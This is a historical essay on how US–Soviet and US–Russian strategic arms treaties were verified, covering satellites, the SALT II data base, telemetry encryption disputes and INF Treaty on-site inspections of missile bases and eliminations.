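# On-site inspection and data exchange in US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms treaties

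## Background: what the treaties limited and how compliance is checked

Between 1972 and 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, and after 1991 Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons by treaty. Throughout, each government wanted to know what the other had built without letting foreign officers move freely through its own missile bases. In the 1970s both relied on satellites and other instruments that worked from outside the other's territory. By the mid-1990s inspectors were living at the gates of missile plants, and visiting teams could name a base, arrive hours later and check how many warheads a single missile carried. Inspections stopped in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

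### The weapons, and what a satellite can count

START I (1991) and New START (2010) limit "strategic offensive arms" but do not define the term, as the State Department acknowledged in its commentary for the Senate, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The term roughly means offensive weapons of intercontinental range, and the treaties specify what they cover by listing particular types.

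An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and flies more than 5,500 kilometres, mostly above the atmosphere. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. A launcher holds and fires a missile, and can be a concrete silo, a heavy truck, a railway car or a submarine's tube. A missile in its launcher counts as deployed. If it is removed for maintenance, both missile and launcher become non-deployed, and under New START the owner had five days to notify the other side.

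The top of a missile carries one or more re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each cone holds one warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In the 1970s both countries began to put several on one missile, each with its own target. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the first treaty, the new Minuteman III missile would increase the Minuteman force from about 1,100 re-entry vehicles to about 2,100, while the United States had no plans to add land-based launchers.

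Once missiles carried multiple warheads, the number of warheads was no longer close to the number of launchers, and only the launchers are easy to see from orbit. Silos take a long time to dig and do not move, submarines spend months in a building yard, and bombers park in the open. Truck-mounted launchers are harder to track, and later treaties had special rules for mobile missiles, but a truck is still a large object that has to be kept somewhere. Satellites cannot photograph the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, because they sit under a cover at the nose of a missile inside a silo or tube.

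Flight tests give limited evidence of how many warheads a missile carries. An observer who tracks a test can count the mock warheads the missile releases or simulates releasing. That count shows the most a missile type has demonstrated it can carry, which may be well above what a given missile carries today. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as New START expired, all 400 deployed American ICBMs carried one warhead each, but about half could carry three. A silo looks the same from above in either case. The submarine missiles carried four or five warheads on average and could carry eight.

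The agreements of the 1970s limited launchers. START I used an attribution rule, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, however many it actually carried. New START counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile. Even under New START, "warhead" was a counting convention. A re-entry vehicle with a conventional explosive counted as one warhead, and so did every nuclear-equipped heavy bomber, though the Arms Control Association gives a bomber's maximum load as 16 to 20 weapons. Counting the weapons on board bombers would have given zero, because neither side kept its bombers loaded from day to day.

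### Four tools of verification

President Obama's May 2010 letter sending New START to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), listed four ways of checking compliance: on-site inspections, notifications, a continuing exchange of data, and national technical means. Historically, these methods came into use in roughly the reverse order.

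National technical means are a state's own tools for gathering intelligence remotely, such as satellites, radars and signals interception. They came before on-site inspection partly because inspection had already proved hard to agree on. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, write that Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The 1963 test ban therefore covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could monitor from a distance, and did not ban underground tests.

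The two governments would run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty adds two promises. Each side agrees not to interfere with the other's systems, which rules out blinding or jamming a satellite, and not to hide treaty-limited weapons from them. The second promise has exceptions. Under both START I and New START, for instance, a country could keep using its usual covers at ICBM bases, because a ban would have disrupted normal operations. The early treaties also never defined the term. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found this odd because the treaties defined so many less important things in detail, and thought the omission "virtually guarantees misunderstanding and political friction".

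In a data exchange, each side gives the other a list of its treaty-limited weapons and facilities, with their numbers, types and locations. The other side can then check specific claims instead of searching for every weapon without knowing whether it has missed any. A treaty-limited missile found anywhere off the list immediately raises a question about compliance. Later treaties listed individual weapons. Under New START, every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number known to both sides.

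A list goes out of date, so each country also has to report changes. A notification is a message in an agreed format reporting, for example, that a missile has moved or that a crew has converted a bomber. Notifications can come before or after the event. Under New START, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory. According to the State Department's analysis, the purpose was to help American satellites follow the movement.

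According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for Congress, START I inspections were meant to confirm what governments had already learned from satellites and declared data, not to provide an independent source of information. Early in a treaty's life, baseline inspections compared the first declared data with what was at a site. Later, short-notice inspections were limited by a yearly quota, and the host learned which site the team had chosen only hours before it arrived. For portal monitoring, resident inspectors kept a permanent watch over the gates and perimeter of a missile plant.

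A hypothetical example shows how the four work together. Suppose a country declares ten missiles at a base, with serial numbers 1 to 10, and number 7 needs repair. The country sends a notification that number 7 has left for a repair plant, and both governments change the base's entry from ten to nine. New START limited a missile's transit between declared sites to 30 days, so number 7 must appear in another site's entry within about a month. If inspectors choose this base a week after the missile leaves, they should find nine missiles, none of them number 7.

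If inspectors find ten missiles at a base after the host reported that one of the ten had left, the missile may never have left, someone may have made a clerical error, or the host may have put an undeclared missile in the empty place. An undeclared missile's serial number will either be missing from the list or belong to a missile that should be elsewhere. A satellite may also have photographed a missile transporter on the road on a day when the host reported no movement. None of these facts proves much alone, but the host has to keep all of them consistent without knowing which base the inspectors will pick next.

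So a government that wanted an eleventh missile would do better to keep it away from declared bases altogether. It would then need a separate hiding place with its own guards, crews and maintenance, any of which satellites might detect. The Congressional Research Service describes this as the costlier and riskier way to cheat. Ordinary inspections are also least likely to catch it, since inspectors mostly go to declared sites. The main defence against a missile that has never been declared and never comes near a declared site is still national technical means.

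### Monitoring, judgement and "effective verification"

Monitoring is the collection of facts, such as how many missiles were at a base on a given day. Verification, as used here, is the judgement that follows about whether the other side has complied with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service uses "verification" more broadly, for the whole process from treaty text to response, but it also separates the two steps. Analysts collect and sort the information, and political leaders then evaluate it, which the Service calls an essentially political step. Leaders may have to interpret vague treaty text or rely on incomplete evidence, and they may decide that a breach is real but too minor to pursue. They then have to choose a response, from quietly raising a question in the treaty's joint commission to withdrawing from the treaty.

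Monitoring cannot remove all doubt about compliance, so governments needed a standard for how much doubt to accept. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective verification". Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, explained the term in a speech to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987. The text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if it did, "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". He added that this ability would deter violations.

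Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed the week before, and he didn't claim that it would expose every hidden missile. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer even a hope of that, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil. He argued that a hidden missile would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain its support bases without the United States noticing. He made the same argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee early in 1988. According to a press report of the hearings, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he offered the senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence" and said that Moscow could maintain a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

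Reagan officials had said that effective verification should also catch violations of no military importance, because it hurt the United States politically if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. Nitze's definition omits this requirement and sounds much like the 1970s standard. The Congressional Research Service likewise found the two standards quite similar in practice, at least when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

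One weakness of the standard is that what counts as "militarily significant" depends on the size of the arsenals. Twenty hidden missiles would hardly matter between countries with thousands of warheads each, but they would matter a great deal if each side had cut down to fifty. The same inspections could therefore be good enough for one treaty and far too weak for a deeper one. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s raised a second objection. They believed that the United States would detect Soviet violations but lack the weapons or the will to respond. If they were right, better monitoring would not have helped, because the standard also requires a response, which inspectors cannot provide.

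### The agreements

The table gives the six agreements that matter most here. "All four" means national technical means, data exchange, notifications and inspections.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Ended | What it limited | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977, end of its five-year term | Numbers of ICBM and SLBM launchers | National technical means |
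| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | Lapsed in the mid-1980s | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower limits for multiple-warhead missiles | National technical means; a simple agreed data base |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | August 2019, US withdrawal | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | All four, plus portal monitoring |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 attributed warheads | All four, plus portal monitoring and exchange of flight-test data |
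| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011, replaced by New START | No more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not; 1,550 warheads | All four, plus limited exchange of flight-test data |

The INF Treaty covered missiles of less than intercontinental range, but it is included here because it supplied the verification methods for the strategic treaties. Nitze reported in the same speech that Soviet negotiators had accepted every type of INF inspection for START as well, and had agreed in principle to go further. START needed more because it would limit weapons where INF banned them. Once a country under a ban has destroyed its declared stock, any remaining missile is a violation, whereas a limit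 leaves most missiles legal, so they have to be counted. The INF inspections ended in May 2001 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020), some eighteen years before the treaty did.

The SALT I Interim Agreement, whose dates NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* records, ran for only five years, and START I did not take effect until December 1994. For the seventeen years in between, no treaty in force capped either side's long-range missiles and bombers. Restraint in that period rested on political promises, including a mutual one to respect SALT II for as long as the other side did. The Federation of American Scientists' statement in February 2026 that there was no treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972 is therefore not strictly correct. Errors in treaty dates can also distort accounts of how long the limits lasted. The State Department's analysis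 of New START says the INF Treaty was signed on 1 June 1987, half a year too early, and Mayhew and colleagues say SALT II was in force in 1979, then note a few lines later that it was never ratified.

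## 1969–1979: SALT, verification from a distance and the agreed data base

When American and Soviet delegations met in November 1969 to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), their governments had been arguing about inspection for more than twenty years with little result. In 1946, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, a United Nations commission took up an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its members debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became a nuclear power and the commission stopped working. The test-ban talks got further because Moscow accepted a few inspections in principle, but by early 1963 it would allow no more than three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspection also failed after the Cuban missile crisis. Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official, helped plan how inspectors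 would confirm that the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, but he recalled in an oral history, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), that nobody carried out the plan.

Satellites offered a way round the problem, but in the early 1960s the United States did not admit that it photographed other countries from space. Garthoff was executive secretary of a secret committee, set up in 1962, that considered what officials might say about the programme in public and generally decided they should say nothing. The committee also discussed how to get Moscow, and the world, to accept satellite photography as legitimate. SALT I went a long way towards this without anyone having to mention satellites. By promising not to interfere with "national technical means", the Soviet government in effect agreed to let American satellites photograph its missile fields. The treaties never defined the term, an omission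 that SIPRI's researchers found odd. The reason may be that a definition would have forced both governments to describe systems they preferred not to discuss.

The negotiators then limited what each side could count with those systems. The Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers, which in practice meant silos, and capped the number of missile tubes on submarines. In Article V, each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems and not to use deliberate concealment, though it could keep its existing construction and overhaul practices.

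One drawback of relying on remote means was that the agreement did not limit multiple warheads. The United States proposed a ban on them during the talks but attached a demand for on-site inspection. An American participant, interviewed by WGBH, thought a ban on flight tests would have been "the real handle" on verification, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile and each side could watch the other's tests from a distance. Senior Soviet officials later told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban. By his account, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, believed the Soviets would refuse but was not sure enough to let the delegation propose one. Nobody can now settle who was right. Within a few years both countries had deployed hundreds of missiles with multiple warheads.

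### Whose numbers?

The Interim Agreement froze each side's ICBM launchers at existing levels without giving a figure, and the Soviet total that American officials used in public was their own estimate. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington throughout the SALT years, described the general practice in May 1994 at a meeting of former US and Soviet officials on the Carter years. According to the transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994), he said that Soviet negotiators never mentioned a figure for their own nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one and then agreed or disagreed. "Sometimes we would add or subtract", he said, but all the numbers and weapon names were American.

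Soviet diplomats themselves did not know the figures being kept from the Americans. The best-known story about this appears in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (1974), a magazine article by the political scientist Graham Allison. At an early session Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman missile or the Soviet SS-9 was larger. The SS-9 was far larger, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the delegation, broke in to correct him. Ogarkov later urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

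The exact words attributed to Ogarkov deserve some caution because Allison was not at the talks and his account is second-hand. It appeared six years before *Doubletalk* (1980), the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, and also predates *Endgame*, Strobe Talbott's history of SALT II, so it cannot have come from either book. Allison took his title from *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks, and may have found the story there too.

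There is much better evidence for the anecdote's portrayal of Soviet diplomats. Garthoff, who was executive secretary of the American delegation and held most of its informal talks with Soviet delegates, remembered that Semenov avoided exploratory discussions with Smith and appointed two subordinates to hold them. This kept him out of direct discussions of subjects in which he "didn't have that much expertise". In another session of the 1994 meeting, whose transcript the National Security Archive holds, Dobrynin went further and said that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons. He recalled that in his telegrams he called one Soviet bomber the Backfire, its Western name, because he had no other, and that he had seen it only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, whether the diplomats negotiating could visit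 a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, but this was impossible because the aircraft were top secret.

Dobrynin was speaking fifteen years after the events and liked a good story, but the analyst Benjamin Lambeth had reached a similar conclusion from other evidence in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* (1990). Lambeth wrote that before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had close to a monopoly on military policy and, to a considerable degree, on arms control positions. So a data exchange would have required Soviet officers to give a foreign government information that they withheld from their own diplomats. The General Staff did not announce plans to declassify broad information about the size and equipment of Soviet forces until September 1988 (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

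### The SALT II data base

Against that background, the documents the Soviet delegation signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 were a departure. Alongside SALT II, the two sides signed a memorandum setting out agreed numbers of strategic weapons as of 1 November 1978 (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists 1979). Each side also gave the other a separate declaration of what it possessed on the day of signature. The memorandum and the declarations used the same ten categories. Three of these, all concerning ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, stood at zero throughout. The table shows the other seven.

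| Category | US, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Fixed ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers for multiple-warhead missiles | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| SLBM launchers for multiple-warhead missiles | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
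| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers for cruise missiles with ranges over 600 km | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The June declaration shows that Dobrynin exaggerated when he said that the Soviet side never gave a figure. Soviet missile launchers and bombers totaled 2,504, which was 104 more than SALT II's first ceiling of 2,400 and 254 more than the later one of 2,250. The Soviet Union had thus formally acknowledged how many weapons it would have to give up. The American total was 2,283, only 33 above the lower ceiling.

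By later standards the data base contained very little. It gave no locations, serial numbers or warhead counts, and it left out missiles that were not in launchers. It was also out of date almost at once, because between November and June the Soviet Union added 32 launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs without changing its overall ICBM total. The memorandum therefore required both sides to update the figures when the treaty entered into force. After that, an agreed statement to Article XVII required them to update the data base at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled routine questions.

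Moscow's reasons for agreeing to all this are poorly documented. It probably agreed partly because the table gave away few secrets, since American satellites could already count nearly everything in it. American pressure probably mattered too. Dobrynin remembered that in 1978 the Americans requested so many concessions on verification, each supposedly needed to get the treaty through the Senate, that the Soviet government held a special discussion about them and became suspicious. But he also remarked that neither ratification nor verification bothered the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, very much, which is hard to reconcile with the natural explanation that Moscow accepted the data base to help ratification.

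The Americans had learned from earlier agreements to want everything written down. At the 1994 meeting, one of them gave the example of missile silos, where a 5 per cent increase in dimensions turned out to mean a 15 per cent increase in volume. A silo 5 per cent wider and 5 per cent deeper holds about 16 per cent more (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), which leaves room for a noticeably bigger missile.

The American government could already count Soviet silos, but it cared about getting the number from the Soviet Union because an American estimate would not bind Soviet officials. Suppose that, a year after signature, American analysts had counted 1,410 Soviet ICBM launchers. If the only earlier figure had been American, Soviet officials could have replied that the Americans had miscounted the first time, and the two sides would have argued about the quality of American intelligence. Once the Soviet Union had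 declared 1,398, it would have had to account for the other twelve, and the two sides could at least have argued about whether those twelve were new or were test launchers, which did not count towards the limits.

To agree on a number, the two sides also had to agree on what to count. Otherwise, two honest counts could have differed by hundreds. The United States still had 177 launchers for its retired Atlas and Titan I missiles, partly dismantled but presumably visible from orbit. Under the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, these did not count. The text also provided that once one launcher of a type had been tested with an ICBM, every launcher of that type counted, except test and training launchers.

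None of this guaranteed that the declared figures were true. A government could declare 1,398 launchers and hide more, and SALT II gave neither side the right to inspect the other's sites. But a declaration made being caught more damaging, because an undeclared launcher would now be evidence of a false statement as well as of an extra weapon.

### Encrypted test flights

Some of SALT II's limits concerned things that photographs do not show. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and the treaty treated an existing missile as a new type if its owner changed its weight or dimensions by more than 5 per cent. To apply that rule, analysts relied heavily on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Engineers need these readings to check the engines and guidance, but foreign listening stations can record them too. Analysts can then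 work out the missile's weight, how much it can lift and when it releases its re-entry vehicles.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt part of this data, and in early 1979 the revolution in Iran cost the United States its listening posts near the main Soviet test range. In a 1994 discussion transcribed by Savranskaya and Welch, Cyrus Vance, who had been President Carter's secretary of state, brought up the loss unprompted as "a very important thing" that made verification harder still. He said that anyone trying to get a treaty ratified had to answer the senator who said "you haven't proved that we can verify it". Doubts about American intelligence were part of the public argument even before the loss. In June 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that without adequate monitoring a series of small violations might alter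 the military balance.

Soviet leaders seem to have seen much of this as domestic politics. Dobrynin complained that before the Vienna summit the Americans had asked Moscow's permission for reconnaissance flights along the Soviet–Turkish border. He did not know why they needed it, and Moscow was firmly against it. He cited the request as an example of the trivial ones Washington kept making, but it was probably not trivial, because the flights could have replaced some of what the stations in Iran had collected.

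The compromise on encryption, a common understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II, let each side transmit its test data by any method, including encryption, but barred it from deliberately denying the other side telemetry when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. It did not specify which readings verification required. American officials could not name the ones they needed without revealing what they could intercept, but unless they did, Soviet engineers could encrypt almost anything and say that it had no bearing on the treaty.

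The quarrel over encryption continued despite the rule. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, unnamed congressional sources accused the Soviet Union of encrypting test data from the missile for its new Typhoon submarines and from a version of the SS-18, its largest ICBM. The magazine described these and other Soviet actions as "questionable or illegal". It was hard to be more definite, because even proven encryption broke the rule only if it hid something that the other side needed to verify the treaty. START I later replaced this test with much stricter rules.

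### Observance without ratification

At the Vienna summit, the two governments said in a joint statement of principles that future limits must be verifiable by national technical means, with "cooperative measures" to help where appropriate. Neither government still committed itself to inspection in the next round of talks. Brezhnev also confirmed to President Carter in Vienna that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, a commitment Carter called essential to the treaty. The figure was not in the data base because the treaty did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. It was also hard to verify, because satellites cannot easily check how many aircraft leave a factory.

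SALT II never reached a vote in the Senate. In the late summer of 1979 a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba interrupted the debate. According to a later Los Angeles Times opinion article, *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*, the Senate majority leader was still looking for a new date when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. After that, Carter could not ask for ratification. The treaty never entered into force, so the two sides were never required to update the data base and did not add to their declarations of June 1979.

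Carter and Brezhnev promised each other to respect the treaty's terms anyway, and President Reagan later renewed the promise, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The arrangement lasted until 1986, when the Reagan administration announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits.

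## 1987–1991: the INF Treaty opens bases to inspectors

In 1986, the year the Reagan administration gave up the SALT II limits, the Soviet government agreed to let foreign military inspectors see army exercises, but not missiles, on its territory. That September, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries adopted the Stockholm Document. It required a government planning an exercise with more than 17,000 troops to announce it 42 days ahead and invite the other signatories to watch. The government also could not refuse a four-officer inspection team. Quotas kept inspections rare, with only five among all the signatories in 1987, but accepting them was still a large step for Moscow. Joseph Harahan notes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US inspection agency's official history, that in the 1950s and 1960s the two powers had agreed to on-site inspection only for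 Antarctica and outer space, which did not involve inspecting Soviet territory.

Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled soon after they began in 1981. Reagan offered to keep new American missiles out of Europe if Moscow scrapped its own, above all the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. Brezhnev proposed a freeze instead, and in late 1983 the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and over the next two years came to accept the American aim of eliminating these weapons. On 23 April 1987 his negotiators in Geneva presented a draft treaty that included on-site inspections.

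Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, later explained the change as a matter of principle. In a memoir passage that Harahan reprints, he wrote that openness was the main condition for any kind of progress, and that Europe's governments had crossed a historical threshold when they accepted inspection at Stockholm. The change was probably also part of a bargain, since Moscow wanted the American missiles out of Europe and Washington had been asking for inspection for more than thirty years. Gorbachev still made large concessions, agreeing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and to open about four times as many sites.

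### The memorandum of sites and missiles

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Its accompanying memorandum was much more detailed than the SALT II data base of 1979, which gave national totals. The memorandum listed the coordinates of each base, depot, test range and factory to the second of latitude and longitude, along with the missiles, launchers and support equipment kept there. It also gave the length, diameter and weight of each missile stage and included photographs of each type. Site diagrams marked the boundary inside which inspectors could move.

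When the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, the two governments exchanged updated lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment. The United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites in America and Western Europe. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites at home, in East Germany and in Czechoslovakia. Together, the two lists contained 7,771 items.

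The negotiators had left many practical questions out of the treaty text. In the spring of 1988 American and Soviet officers met in Moscow, Washington and Vienna and settled more than a hundred of them, from the call signs of aircraft to the notebooks and torches that inspectors could carry. The US Senate delayed its final debate until the two governments had exchanged formal notes in May on nine questions about what the treaty meant. The notes covered, among other points, the smallest part of each missile system that inspectors could look for. Inspectors could open a building, vehicle or crate only if it was large enough to hold that part.

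Notices of inspections and missile movements went through two new communications centres, which the governments had agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American one was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. Their staffs used more than three dozen standard message formats for this treaty alone.

### The baseline round, summer 1988

In baseline inspections, inspectors compared the memorandum with what was at each site. These inspections had to take place between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, and both countries carried them out between 1 July and 29 August 1988. A team could have up to ten members, at least two of whom had to speak the host's language. It could spend 24 hours on site and look inside anything large enough to hold a treaty item.

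The first American team, led by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps, landed in Moscow on 1 July. After the required four-hour wait, he named an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia. His team flew there with Soviet escorts, heard a briefing from the base commander and began work at about four the next morning. The inspection took about eight of the 24 hours allowed.

According to Harahan, American teams had made 114 baseline inspections by the end of August, covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. The exception was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where resident inspectors began permanently monitoring the gates that July. He counts 31 Soviet inspections, which covered every American site. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a later status report, gives 117 and 34 without explaining the difference. Harahan writes that the two sides' inspectors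 recorded 7,681 items in total, 90 fewer than the two governments had declared, but he does not comment on the gap. Some of the missing items may already have been scrapped, because the Soviet Union began destroying missiles in July.

The baseline round was a weak test of honesty. Both hosts knew that inspectors would visit every site within two months, and both had rehearsed with mock inspections, so a government with a missile to hide would have moved it before July. But the round produced figures that both sides had checked, and inspectors who later found an extra missile or a longer canister could compare it with those figures.

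The reference had to include the missiles' dimensions, and the Americans had to persist to get those for the SS-20. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as head of the inspection agency about a year after the treaty took effect, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie recalled that Soviet officers at first refused access to the missile itself, saying it was so unstable outside its temperature-controlled canister that they never took it out. They eventually took one out and separated its two stages, which the Americans measured and weighed with their own instruments. At six Soviet sites, the same American team randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment of each type. All later American inspectors used the team's measurements, and a Soviet team did the same work on the American weapons.

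### Watching the missiles destroyed

Neither side could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were present. The host announced the place and dates 30 days ahead, and the visitors gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival. These inspection teams could have up to 20 members and stayed until the host had finished the batch. The treaty allowed 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest.

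Each country had its own methods of destroying missiles. Soviet crews blew up most of their ballistic missiles. In the first six months, the treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 by launching them, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s. A Soviet officer told Lajoie that this was the "natural" death of a missile. The Americans bolted the rocket motors of their Pershing missiles to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. They had already removed the warheads and guidance systems, so the Soviet inspectors did not see any nuclear explosives destroyed. The Americans sawed their cruise missiles in half.

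The table combines Harahan's figures with those of the On-Site Inspection Agency.

| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | USSR | 80 | 5 October 1988 |
| Pershing IA | US | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| SS-12 | USSR | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-5 | USSR | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SS-23 | USSR | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
| SS-4 | USSR | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
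| Ground-launched cruise missile | US | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
| Pershing II | US | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| SS-20 | USSR | 654 | 12 May 1991 |

These add up to the 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles listed in the memorandum. Both countries finished eliminating their missiles on time, and the agency sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet eliminations.

The negotiators had also worried about the last months, when a few remaining SS-20s, with three warheads each, might face an equal number of single-warhead Pershing IIs. So by the 29th month each side could keep launchers for missiles carrying no more than 171 warheads in total. For the Soviet Union that meant at most 57 SS-20s.

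The visit Lajoie remembered best was to Kapustin Yar, a missile test range near Volgograd. His inspectors were measuring an SS-20 in its open canister when a rainstorm began, and several stepped inside to keep dry. Four years earlier he had been an army attaché in Moscow, and he thought that coming within a hundred miles of the range then would have got him into serious trouble.

### Closing a base

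A country could declare a base closed once the missiles were gone and it had removed the launchers and support equipment, destroyed the special shelters and launch pads, and ended all training, storage and repair connected with the banned missiles. The other side then had 60 days to send ten inspectors for up to 24 hours. If nobody came, the site still counted as closed, but both governments chose to inspect every site.

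On 1 July 1988, for example, two trains left Novosysoyevka, an SS-12 base near the Pacific coast. One carried 14 launchers to a destruction site in Byelorussia, 7,200 kilometres away, and the other carried 20 missiles to Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had told the United States in advance when the trains would leave and where they were going. The launchers and missiles had to travel separately so that no missile could be fired on the way. The other 17 missiles followed within a week, and on 1 October an American team came to confirm that the base was empty. During a five-week trip of about 37,000 kilometres, the team also watched missiles being destroyed at two other sites.

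Sixteen Soviet sites and five American ones were already empty when the treaty took effect, so a single visit to each served as both baseline and closeout inspection. Harahan counts 133 American closeout inspections by August 1991, spread fairly evenly over the three years. Soviet inspectors carried out 31, with seven in the first year, none in the second and 24 in the third. The numbers differed because the Soviet Union had scattered its missiles over many small bases that it could close one by one, while the United States kept most of its missiles at a few large European bases until the final year.

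Sites stayed on the list after they closed. Lajoie said his inspectors could return at any point in the treaty's life to a former missile base in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly to become a sanatorium.

### A short-notice inspection, step by step

Short-notice inspections, also called quota inspections, let a team return to almost any declared site, open or closed, to check for banned missiles or equipment. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The Soviet Union made its first on 27 September 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*, ten inspectors arrived that day at Rhein-Main Air Base near Frankfurt and announced that they had come for a short-notice inspection.

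Suppose an American team wants to inspect Kansk, a missile base in central Siberia. At least 16 hours before the team lands, Washington sends Moscow the names of the inspectors and aircrew, their arrival time and the time when the team chief will name the site to be inspected. Washington does not name the site in this message. The team flies from Japan to the treaty's eastern point of entry, Ulan-Ude, near Lake Baikal. Soviet escorts meet the plane and stay with the inspectors from then on.

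Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team chief hands over the name and coordinates of Kansk. The Soviet escorts then have nine hours to get the team there, about 1,100 kilometres away, so they need an aircraft standing by. By then the host has known for at least 20 hours that inspectors were coming, but it has at most nine hours to prepare the right base. It could have narrowed the possibilities a little when it heard that the team was landing at Ulan-Ude, because Lajoie counted only 33 inspectable sites in Siberia and the Far East, but that was still too many to prepare for every visit.

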